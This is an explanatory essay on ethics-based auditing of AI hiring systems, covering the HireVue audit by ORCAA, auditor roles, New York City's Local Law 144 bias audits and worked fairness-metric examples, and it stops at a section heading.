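# Ethics-based auditing of AI systems: how auditors and system owners develop the method together

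## What an ethics-based audit is and who takes part

Ethics-based auditing checks whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, keeps to stated ethical principles that go beyond what the law requires. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the word "audit" to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts aloud. Modern auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. AI auditing keeps the idea that someone independent should examine something and give an opinion on it.

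HireVue sells software that scores job applicants. In 2019 the company published principles for its own use of AI, committing to benefit society, promote diversity and fairness, help people make better decisions, protect privacy and data, and validate and test continuously. It later hired outside auditors. Zuloaga (2021) explained in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's site, that HireVue did so because it wanted to meet or exceed its own ethical principles as well as legal standards. One of the auditors was O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

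In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited only one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers (*Description of Algorithmic Audit*, 2020). Applicants answer interview questions on a webcam and play psychometric games. The software scores them on eight competencies, such as adaptability, and ranks them. The highest-ranked applicants go on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a human reviewer looks at the rest.

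The audit had four steps. ORCAA first defined the use case and read HireVue's documents. It then asked people with a stake in the software, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" They were HireVue employees, a client, a fairness researcher and groups speaking for minority and neuro-atypical candidates. Next, ORCAA mapped their concerns onto a grid called the "Ethical Matrix" and discussed with HireVue which were the most pressing. The last step produced lists of tasks for HireVue.

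One concern involved the roughly 5% of videos that the software set aside for human scoring because they held too little content. The rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough of these answers, then let the algorithm score them, and the gap in the rate closed. ORCAA gave no figures on whether those candidates did any better as a result.

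ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". This finding is limited because ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of how far the repairs had progressed, and on the company's assurances and certificates for data security. So the audit dealt mainly with one of the five principles, diversity and fairness.

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, define an ethics-based audit as a structured process in which someone assesses an entity's present or past behaviour for consistency with relevant principles or norms. In HireVue's case, the entity is the assessment software, the four steps are the structure, and the published principles are the baseline, at least on paper. Mökander and Axente (2021), in a paper of the same title, call the mechanism "soft" because no law requires it,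 yet "formal" because the organisation officially states and documents it. They also allow an auditor either to compare a system with an existing standard or to ask open-ended questions about how it works, as ORCAA mostly did.

An ethics-based audit can examine more than the law covers. Under the four-fifths rule in American hiring guidelines, a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93, which satisfies the rule. ORCAA included that test, but some applicants also did not understand what the assessment was looking for, which a ratio of pass rates does not measure.

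When Mökander and colleagues wrote, more than 75 organisations had issued ethical guidelines for AI, which broadly agreed but had little effect on daily work. Software developers told interviewers that ethics mattered in principle but seemed remote from the problems they dealt with. Principles make a system mechanical if people read them strictly and give no guidance if people read them loosely. For example, "promote diversity and fairness" does not tell an engineer what to do with an applicant who says "I don't know". A company can also abuse this looseness by picking whichever principles justify what it already does ("ethics shopping") or making ethical claims that it cannot back up ("ethics bluewashing"). An audit at least obliges the company to produce evidence.

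The same authors write "ethics-based" rather than "ethical" because they mean an audit against ethical principles, not an audit conducted ethically or the ethical use of AI in auditing. The wording also fits their view that such an audit is not morally good in itself. An organisation may write its own baseline, and although they ask for coherent and justifiable principles, a company with undemanding principles could presumably pass a very thorough audit.

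### Four roles

Mökander and colleagues divide the work among four parties. The owner organisation is accountable to the outside world for how its systems behave. Its management has to reach the organisation's goals, including its ethical commitments, so it must find and carry out the steps that keep a system sound. Management must also give the auditor information and enough access to test the system in ordinary and unusual situations. The auditor must give the owner an objective review, checking the owner's claims and making sure that the records would let the owner answer questions from an authority or from a person about whom the system has made a decision. Regulators monitor the owner on behalf of the government and those people. They can support voluntary audits with common reporting formats and criteria. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021)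 also propose that governments authorise the auditing agencies and keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions.

Management remains responsible for the system throughout an audit. The audit supplies information, and managers decide what to do with it. For example, ORCAA's task lists included steps that HireVue planned to take, and HireVue would have been responsible if it had dropped them.

The hiring case fits the four-role scheme imperfectly. No regulator took part in the process that ORCAA described. Applicants, who have the most to lose, have no role of their own because regulators represent them in the scheme. Mökander and colleagues want audits to draw on a range of stakeholders, and ORCAA interviewed advocacy groups, but being interviewed is a much smaller part in an audit than having one of the four roles.

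The auditor must work outside the owner's regular chain of command. This reduces the risk of collusion and makes it easier to say who is to blame when something goes wrong. According to the 2021 account, the auditor can be a government body, a contractor, an industry association or even a designated unit inside the owner's organisation.

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) classify auditors by their relationship to the system's owner. A first-party auditor works inside the owner's organisation, a second-party auditor works for the owner under contract, and a third-party auditor has no contract with the owner. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the same categories and counts the big accounting firms as second-party auditors. ORCAA was a second-party auditor by this definition, though Zuloaga called it a third party.

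Zuloaga had some precedent for that. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report a convention in which the second party is a customer, such as a public agency checking software it buys, and the third party is an ostensibly independent body hired for the audit. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "third-party audit" unless they also know who paid for the audit.

An auditor's tie to the system owner affects what the auditor can see and publish. In Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock explained that in-house teams should be able to do excellent work but do not disclose the problems they find, and that contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Third-party auditors do publish, but they have the least access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent outsiders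 to have deep, secure access to non-public information. It deals with the safety and security of the most capable general-purpose AI, a narrower subject than ethics, but its vocabulary is useful. Verification confirms a particular claim, evaluation measures or analyses a property, and "assessment" covers either or both. In these terms, ORCAA evaluated HireVue's software but did not verify the claims about repairs.

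### What an auditor can examine

The "entity" in the 2021 definition can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, and an auditor can also examine a process. At HireVue, an auditor might examine the scoring model, the data science team, the team's routine for testing a model before release, or the conduct of the manager who approves the release. Mökander and colleagues regard these options as complementary.

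They also distinguish audits by the question the auditor asks. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind decisions, such as whether a candidate's facial movements should count towards a score. HireVue had begun to remove such features before ORCAA arrived. A code audit reviews the source code. An impact audit examines which effects the outputs have on people, how severe they are and how common, for example the share of videos in each ethnic group that the software set aside. They want all three together, partly because most serious failures of automated systems result from flawed requirements, not coding errors. A reviewer could find no bugs in a hiring program's code and still miss that it was scoring the wrong thing.

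Audits also differ in the evidence they use. A process audit uses interviews and documents to examine how an organisation builds and oversees AI. ORCAA's audit was mostly of this type. A technical audit examines the code, the data or the outputs. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe one from the same industry, in which the researchers Wilson and Mislove, under contract to the candidate-screening company pymetrics, examined the company's code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data.

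Mökander calls the technology-oriented approach "narrow" and the process-oriented one "broad", and explains what each is good for. The narrow approach suits a search for discrimination, since an outsider can feed inputs to a system and study the outputs without the owner's permission. Finding the source of the discrimination usually requires the broad approach, which examines how the organisation works. Understanding the short answers at HireVue required both, because counting showed that the groups differed, but only knowledge of the screening rule explained why.

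### Neighbouring practices

An ethics-based audit differs from certification, in which a third party issues an official document attesting to a status. An audit may instead produce a list of tasks, and an organisation can audit itself for purely internal use. HireVue's publicity blurred this distinction. ORCAA issued no certificate, but Zuloaga quoted the "work as advertised" sentence as ORCAA's conclusion and called the audited assessment "representative", although ORCAA had written that the use case was not necessarily representative. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of an AI monitoring company, objected in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that turning the analysis into marketing material undermined the whole field. Some auditors want audits to be more like certification. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an external audit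 to reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that others can act on it.

A legal compliance audit takes its baseline from the law. HireVue is again a hard case. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit, but HireVue and another vendor decided to take on the auditing themselves, as Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* reported. The baseline was still a statute, and the 2021 definition depends on what lies beyond the law, so this looks like a voluntary compliance audit. HireVue's own descriptions have also shifted toward compliance. Its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says that the company's outside audits test against professional and regulatory standards.

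An impact assessment is harder to distinguish from an audit. Raji and colleagues describe an audit as comparing a product's behaviour with clear expectations, and an impact assessment as a more open-ended study of the consequences of releasing the product at all, usually carried out by the organisation itself. Yet their own example of a third-party audit is a human rights impact assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to conduct in 2018. Mökander and colleagues also found that existing frameworks for ethics-based auditing converge on a procedure built around impact assessment, which blurs the line further. The remaining difference is mostly that an audit needs a standard set beforehand, without which the exercise is an impact assessment.

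The audits described so far assume that the owner cooperates. In an adversarial audit, outsiders examine a system without the owner's help, usually to expose harm. The news organisation ProPublica audited a program that scored criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Similarly, the campaign group EPIC filed a complaint alleging that HireVue violated the OECD's principles on AI, according to EPIC's *Consumer Cases*. Owners can make such work difficult, and some have gone to court to stop auditors from gathering data, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*.

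Writers disagree about whether adversarial work counts as auditing. Mökander counts both collaborative and adversarial audits as ethics-based, while Raji and colleagues note that convention does not treat the work of journalists, academics and non-profits as audits. The 2021 papers describe the collaborative kind, in which auditor and owner work out methods together. Twitter combined the two in 2021. After users noticed bias in the way its software cropped pictures, the company published the code and offered cash prizes to anyone who could demonstrate harm. Twitter provided the access and the money, as in a collaborative audit, but participants chose their own methods and won by finding faults, as in an adversarial one.

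## The case for working out the method together

Mökander and colleagues want both the auditor and the system owner to help decide, before an ethics-based audit starts, what to ask and how to find the answers. They write that an audit offers "a playbook" but doesn't supply the answers. The auditor makes sure that the owner faces the right questions and answers them adequately, and "auditors and systems owners work together to develop context-specific methods". They call such an audit "dialectic", meaning constructive and collaborative.

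In their commentary, Mökander and Floridi call for a dialectic process, but they give the auditor only the job of ensuring that the right questions come up, and they do not mention joint methods.

Being dialectic is one of seven criteria that Mökander and colleagues set for a good audit:

- Holistic: the auditor treats the system as part of a wider arrangement of people and organisations, and compares it with the available alternatives.
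- Traceable: the parties record decisions and who was responsible for them, so that others can follow up.
- Accountable: unethical behaviour leads to proportionate sanctions.
- Strategic: the organisation's policies and incentives favour its ethical values.
- Dialectic: auditor and owner work constructively together.
- Continuous: the auditor keeps monitoring the system's effects over time.
- Driving re-design: findings feed into the next version of the system.

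The authors call the list of criteria aspirational and doubt that any audit will meet all of them at once. At least two are in tension, because the auditor must collaborate with the owner and also help link the owner's failures to sanctions.

### The two works cited in support

Mökander and colleagues cite one work for each half of their claim. They support the auditor's duty to get the right questions asked with a 2016 conference paper by Bryce Goodman on algorithmic discrimination and the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. Goodman's journal article on the same subject, *Discrimination, Data Sanitisation and Auditing* (2016), discusses how well the regulation deals with discrimination and gives algorithm auditing an important role in addressing its gaps. This is a reason to have audits, regardless of who designs them. Mökander and colleagues also cite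 the conference paper for a different point, that the cost of audits may fall hardest on small companies, which if anything favours cheap standard tests over tailored ones.

For joint methods they cite Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, a paper about an algorithm. It has nothing on how auditors and owners should work together. The algorithm scores how far one can rely on a single prediction from a model that someone has already trained. It estimates how much the prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample of the same kind of data. Retraining the model many times would answer this directly, but at great expense, so the algorithm takes a shortcut. It randomly reweights the training examples, as if some had appeared twice and others not at all, and estimates the parameters that retraining would have produced:

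θ* ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹L(w − w₀)

In this formula, θ̂ is the trained model's parameters, w₀ is the original equal weights and w is the new weights. L contains the gradients, which describe how each training example affects the parameters, and H describes the curvature of the model's total training error. The algorithm repeats the step many times, predicts for the same input with each new set of parameters, and uses the spread of the predictions as its score, with a wider spread meaning that the prediction deserves less trust. On eight standard data sets, the score was generally better than three alternatives at identifying wrong predictions, although on one, about a power plant, no method did much better than chance.

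Parts of Schulam and Saria's work bear on joint methods. An auditor needs the gradients and the curvature to run their algorithm, and will normally need the owner's help to get them. They also note that a low average error can hide large errors on some types of input, so a standard measure may miss what is wrong in a particular case. Yet their remedy is general-purpose, closer to a fixed test than to a method made for one context. They ran the same procedure on data about housing prices, red wine and yachts, and they count it as a strength that the procedure does not depend on how the owner trained the model.

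### The argument and its premises

So the argument has to stand without its citations. It runs roughly as follows. Ethical principles do not determine which tests to use. The owner has facts needed to choose among the possible tests, but also has blind spots that an outsider can see. Questions fixed in advance miss what is specific to a case. The auditor and owner should therefore develop the method together.

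Principles leave the choice of test open. Mökander and colleagues found more than six definitions of fairness in the literature, some of them mutually exclusive. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. The employer hires 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, which makes 40 men and 20 women. Every qualified applicant had the same chance, so the employer satisfies the definition known as equality of opportunity. But the selection rates are 40% and 20%, so the employer fails both demographic parity, which requires equal rates, and the four-fifths rule. To bring the women's rate up to 40%, the employer would have to hire at least 15 unqualified women. A company that has promised "fairness" could defend using either equality of opportunity or demographic parity as its test.

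The claim about the owner's knowledge is true, as the screening rule behind HireVue's gap between ethnic groups showed, but owners may not have all the facts an auditor needs. Mökander and colleagues add that an auditor who does not know which group people belong to cannot tell whether a system treats groups differently, and the owner may not know this either. The relevant facts can also be spread over several organisations. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that employers who use the same hiring tool set different cut-off scores for it. An auditor who works closely with only the vendor, which knows the model, or only the employer, which knows the cut-off, may choose the wrong test.

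There is less direct evidence about blind spots. Mökander and colleagues cite Lauer's *You Cannot Have AI Ethics without Ethics* (2020), which describes the "fallacy of the broken part", people's instinct to look first for a faulty component when a system malfunctions. That instinct misses flawed requirements, which are the usual cause of serious failures. The team that wrote the requirements is presumably not the best judge of them, but the auditor may not be a better one. At HireVue, the people ORCAA interviewed supplied much of the outside view, and the auditor's contribution was to ask them. The premise that system owners have blind spots therefore supports bringing in affected people at least as much as it supports a partnership between auditor and owner.

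A list of questions fixed in advance can cover only the harms that somebody has already thought of. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits of decisions by language models examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, and that regulation also targets specified uses. Harms such as stereotyping in mundane interactions can easily fall outside both, and audit researchers regard the discovery of new harms as underserved. The paper therefore samples everyday activities to look for disparities. It then tests whether the usual indicators, the kind of activity and the size of the disparity, capture which cases people think are most important.

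Still, an auditor can write an open-ended question in advance. ORCAA's question about how the software could fail would suit almost any system, and the answers differ each time. But the auditor can't prepare the follow-up. No one would think to compare how often the software set videos aside for each ethnic group until they learned that it set some aside. So the premise holds much better for measures and evidence than for opening questions.

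### Objections to sharing the method

Even if all of these premises are true, and an audit therefore needs judgement, local facts and an outside view, it does not strictly follow that the owner should share in the judgement. A tax inspector needs a company's books and often its explanations, but does not let the company choose how to check them. An auditor could likewise collect the owner's facts, listen to affected people and then decide alone.

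The best argument for developing the method together is that facts and methods are hard to separate in practice. An auditor often can't tell which facts to ask for until the first results are in, and the owner's staff may be the only people who can explain those results. At HireVue, the company traced much of the gap to very short answers. Management also has to act on the findings, and managers will probably ignore the results of a measure they think is irrelevant to their system. These are good reasons to let the owner work on the method, but they don't justify giving it a veto. The 2021 wording fits this narrower reading, because it makes the auditor responsible for the questions and both parties responsible only for the methods.

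A critic could also say that the owner's cooperation is unnecessary because the law can compel access. Mökander and colleagues partly concede this when they write that ethics-based auditing needs either strong regulatory compulsion or the owner's cooperation to be feasible. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) distinguishes a "Bobby" audit, which checks one set condition, from a looser "Sherlock" audit, in which the auditor pursues several lines of investigation and may build an imitation of the system to study. Both require a right to audit, which either the law or the audited platform can grant. Without that right, the auditor risks prosecution whatever the audit finds. A legislature could therefore authorise open-ended investigations too, so that auditors would not have to rely on the owner's goodwill. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could make owners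 provide an interface through which auditors run any test they like without seeing the model's proprietary parameters.

Compulsion has limits, though. An order to hand over records does not oblige anyone to explain which of ten thousand files matters. Mökander and colleagues worry that companies may withhold insider knowledge and use it to obtain weaker standards. Ethics-based audits also, by definition, cover what the law does not require, so at present often nobody has the power to compel anything. This reply works for voluntary audits as they are now, but it is weaker as a claim about how audits ought to work, because legislators can change who has access.

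The most worrying objection is that an owner who helps to choose the measure can steer towards one that the system passes. Gerchick and colleagues describe a related practice, "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives more flattering numbers. Choosing a convenient principle skews the audit in the same way, but at an earlier stage.

Mökander and colleagues answer that an organisation's choice of fairness definition matters less than whether it publicly states and justifies that choice. They argue that public commitments expose a company to scrutiny and so make ethics shopping harder, and they would revoke the licences of both auditor and owner when a system fails. This answer depends on publication, but contracted auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. As an easy extra precaution, auditor and owner could write down the principles,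 the measures and the reasons for them before anyone sees a result, and record every later change. The owner could still propose an easy measure, but could no longer choose it on the basis that the system had already passed.

### Fixed tests in practice

The remaining objection is that fixed tests are better for some purposes. If two systems are tested the same way, anyone can compare them, and neither owner can negotiate an easier version. But an owner who knows the test can prepare for it. Mökander and colleagues show how an audited party can trick an auditor with the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that changed its cars' exhaust emissions during official tests. Honest developers can also fit a system too closely to a test. The IBM Center for The Business of Government describes a developer who finds that a credit model makes more errors for some groups and mechanically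 adjusts the model's parameters until the gap shrinks. The repair works for the existing population, but it is a "band-aid". The center sees merit in both structured checks and individual judgement.

Madaio and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, developed a fairness checklist with 48 people who work on AI systems. They warned that people may misuse checklists that do not match practitioners' needs, and found that a good one could turn ad hoc habits into a regular process and empower individual employees who raise concerns. The study supports consulting the people who build systems, but it does not show that each audit needs its own method, because the practitioners helped develop one checklist for many systems, without an auditor.

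New York City has tried fixed tests on a larger scale. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, an employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must hire an independent auditor for a bias audit every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

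Local Law 144 prescribes what the auditor must calculate. For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports the share of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two that the tool selects. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

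Such tests are easy to repeat. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their auditing company built to run them, but they also report problems with data reliability and with which groups the tests include.

The median measure shows what a fixed test can miss. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an assessment and 50 of each score above the median, but men have all of the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, even though an employer who interviews only the top 20 will see no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, showed that the measure can underestimate bias in theoretical examples of unequal score distributions and in data from a real recruitment application. They found the same weakness in an earlier draft of the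 rules, which compared groups' average scores. In the example above, an auditor who asked the employer where it set its cut-off would have quickly found the problem.

### What the published audits contain

Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, between July 2023 and early November 2024. These came from about 2% of the Fortune 500, though more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Gerchick and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates and called the result "null compliance". Employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools that a missing audit does not prove a violation.

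In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits they examined contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both figures can be true because a single audit can report a dozen or more ratios.

Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have unknown membership, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). In the example above, 40 of 100 women were selected. With 25 additional applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anything from 0.32 to 0.52, and the impact ratio anything from 0.64 to 1.04 if the men's rate stays at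 0.5. Under the deliberately extreme assumption that all unknown applicants belong to a single group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers instead spread the unknown applicants over the groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Other problems arose because the tests were less standardized than they appear. Under the law's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the point of comparison. The law lets auditors use "test data" if the employer has too few real applicants, and in at least one audit this data consisted of scores from a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the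 same underlying analyses, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave it to the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Owners can also influence a fixed test while its rules are being written, even if they have no say in their own audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues, a study of the public comments on the draft rules found that industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of a covered tool and helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the required tests.

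The city has enforced the law poorly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. In August 2026 the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the review among the main recent developments in the field.

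Much of this evidence shows flaws in this particular law rather than in fixed tests. A clearer definition of the comparison group, a ban on random test data and a working hotline would each improve the fixed tests without any joint development. Several of the ten recommendations by Gerchick and colleagues are for more standardisation, such as a central public archive and a common format. The comptroller's 17 problems also support fixed tests, because a second reviewer could recheck the first one's work only by having the same rules and documents, which would be much harder if every audit had used its own method. The evidence that favours local methods is limited to two points: the median measure ignores the employer's actual cut-off, and the law leaves out some harms altogether. None of these studies compares a fixed audit with a jointly developed one of the same system, so they cannot show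 which would find more problems.

### Common checks with open questions on top

An obvious response is to combine compliance assurance with risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with a set standard, and everyone can apply the same legal checks in the same way. In risk assurance, auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. The auditor and owner can adapt these questions to the case, as they did in a 2021 audit of the drug company AstraZeneca. Mökander and colleagues saw room for this combination in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems would undergo the legally required assessments, and could use an ethics-based audit to show that they also followed their own values.

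In hiring, the auditor would first calculate the impact ratios without input from the owner, using one definition for everybody, and report how far missing data could change them. The auditor would then ask the employer where it sets the cut-off and recalculate the ratios at that point. Next, the two parties would work out together how to investigate questions with no prescribed measure, such as whether applicants understand what the assessment measures, or how it treats people with disabilities. If audits kept finding the same problem, regulators could add a test for it to the common list. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* partly follows this approach. It turns Local Law 144 into set criteria for auditors, but makes governance and risk assessment prerequisites for the prescribed bias measure.

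This design answers the objections about comparison and convenient principles where they matter most, because owners cannot negotiate the legal checks. It also limits the effect of a biased choice of method, since a flattering answer to an open question cannot offset a bad impact ratio. Its weakness is that nobody has to pay for the open part. Mökander and colleagues warn that tools built around minimum requirements give organisations little incentive to do more. Audits under Local Law 144 support this warning, since nearly all those that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed reported only on the categories the law required.

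## Who chooses the principles, the scope, the questions and the measures

The auditor and the system owner must settle seven things before the open part of an audit can work: the principles, scope, questions, measures, thresholds, evidence and what to publish. They are not equally well placed to decide each one.

### Principles and scope

The owner usually chooses the principles. Mökander and colleagues consider this an advantage because a company can pick principles that suit its sector and country. But an owner who chooses alone can leave out whatever is inconvenient. A hiring company that omits autonomy, for example, never has to ask whether applicants can refuse an automated interview. If the auditor chose alone, managers would have to answer for commitments they never made, and they could fairly question the auditor's authority to decide what they owe applicants.

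The auditor can compare the owner's list with a public one, such as the OECD's recommendation on AI, and ask the owner to explain each omission. Published guidelines broadly agree on five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Mökander and colleagues warn that frameworks that grew out of data protection tend to cover only some of these concerns, mainly privacy.

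An agreed list of principles still leaves room for interpretation. Ratti and Graves (2025) point out in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that a company and its auditors may understand "respect for autonomy" differently. Ratti and Graves also doubt that anyone can point to the part of an algorithm that embeds a principle. The company and its auditors therefore need to write down what each principle means for the system in question. In a hiring tool, "autonomy" might mean that applicants can ask for a human interviewer without losing their place.

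The owner usually chooses the scope as well, partly because nobody else has a list of its systems. In the HireVue audit, the company chose the use case, but ORCAA encouraged it to pick a "challenging" one that would raise hard questions about fairness. The audit still left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict things like sales levels or performance reviews for a particular client. Those may well be riskier, since a model built on a manager's past reviews can reproduce the manager's prejudices. An owner who sets the scope alone can submit its safest product and use the result to promote the others. The auditor may not know which systems the owner is about to retire, so it might spend the budget on one of them if it chose alone.

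Sometimes a regulator makes the decision instead of the auditor or the system owner. In 2021 Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination in insurers' use of algorithms, and ORCAA helped the state's insurance regulator put it into effect. According to *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article by ORCAA staff in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the law covers every line of insurance and a long list of protected characteristics. The regulator started with racial and ethnic discrimination in life insurers' decisions about whom to cover and at what price. That is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves other cases, such as a disabled driver's rejected car insurance claim, until later.

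### Questions

Under the 2021 scheme, the auditor must make sure that the right questions come up. This is sensible because the organisation that uses a system often cares most about accuracy, efficiency or profit, which may not be what worries a job applicant, as O'Neil (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Dealing with High Impact AI*. ORCAA therefore begins its audits by asking for whom the system could fail. In a note to the OECD, it recommends a list of items that begin "It would be a problem if" and name a group of people and a harm. An item for a video interview might read: "It would be a problem if applicants with a stammer scored lower than equally able applicants." Whoever writes such an item has to say who gets hurt and how, which a general question like "Have you considered fairness?" doesn't require.

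The owner's staff can improve the questions because they know what the system is supposed to detect. Suppose an auditor asks whether HireVue's scores change when an applicant swaps one word for a near-synonym. In ORCAA's examples, saying "soda" instead of "pop" should perhaps not affect a score, but saying "client" instead of "customer" perhaps should. Without the staff's help, the auditor might report both effects as faults, but an owner working alone would probably ask only whether the system does what its designers intended.

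### Measures: an invented hiring filter

Measures seem technical, so owners often leave them to their data scientists. HireVue had most of its measures in place before ORCAA arrived, including one it had invented, "Ranking AI", which summarises whether a model tends to rank one group above others.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. A company uses a filter to decide which job applicants to interview. It receives applications from 500 people in group A, of whom 250 are qualified, and 500 people in group B, of whom 100 are qualified. In both groups the filter selects 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified.

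The filter selects 225 people from group A (200 qualified and 25 unqualified), or 45%, and 120 people from group B (80 qualified and 40 unqualified), or 24%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.24/0.45, or 0.53, far below the 0.8 minimum under the American four-fifths rule of thumb, even though the filter's error rates are the same in both groups.

To see where the gap comes from, let p be the share of a group that is qualified. Let t be the true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the filter selects, and f the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom it selects. The group's selection rate s is then:

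s = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

Since t and f are the same for both groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives:

s(A) − s(B) = (t − f) × (p(A) − p(B)) = (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

That accounts for the whole difference between 45% and 24%. Awkwardly, the formula also means that the gap widens as the filter gets better at separating qualified from unqualified people, because t − f grows. A perfect filter would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.4, while random selection would give a ratio of about 1.

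The filter looks biased in the other direction when judged by the share of selected people who are qualified, which is 89% in group A (200 of 225) and 67% in group B (80 of 120). A manager who sees those figures may think the filter is too lenient with group B, while an applicant who sees the selection rates may think it is too harsh.

The company cannot satisfy everyone by adjusting the filter's settings. As long as the groups differ in their share of qualified people, equal error rates produce equal selection rates only if the filter passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. Equal error rates produce equal shares of qualified people among those selected only if no unqualified person gets through. Ratti and Graves cite a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues on such conflicts.

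The company does have several ways to change the numbers:

| Filter | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Qualified people selected (A, B) | Unqualified people selected (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 225 | 120 | 0.53 | 200, 80 | 25, 40 |
| More from B | 225 | 180 | 0.80 | 200, 80 | 25, 100 |
| Looser for everyone | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 200, 80 | 100, 160 |
| Fewer from A | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 150, 80 | 0, 40 |
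| Equal share qualified | 225 | 90 | 0.40 | 200, 80 | 25, 10 |

Four fifths of 45% is 36%, so the company could meet the rule by selecting 180 people from group B. If only 80 of them are qualified, as before, the number of unqualified people selected rises from 40 to 100, and the group's false positive rate rises from 10% to 25%. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also limits how the company could do this, because it forbids American employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes.

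Loosening the filter for everyone keeps the error rates equal and meets the rule, but the company interviews 195 more unqualified people. If the company selects fewer people from group A, at least 50 qualified applicants lose their interviews, even if the filter first drops all 25 unqualified ones. If the company wants everyone it selects to be equally likely to be qualified, the ratio falls to 0.4.

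### What "tested for bias" conceals

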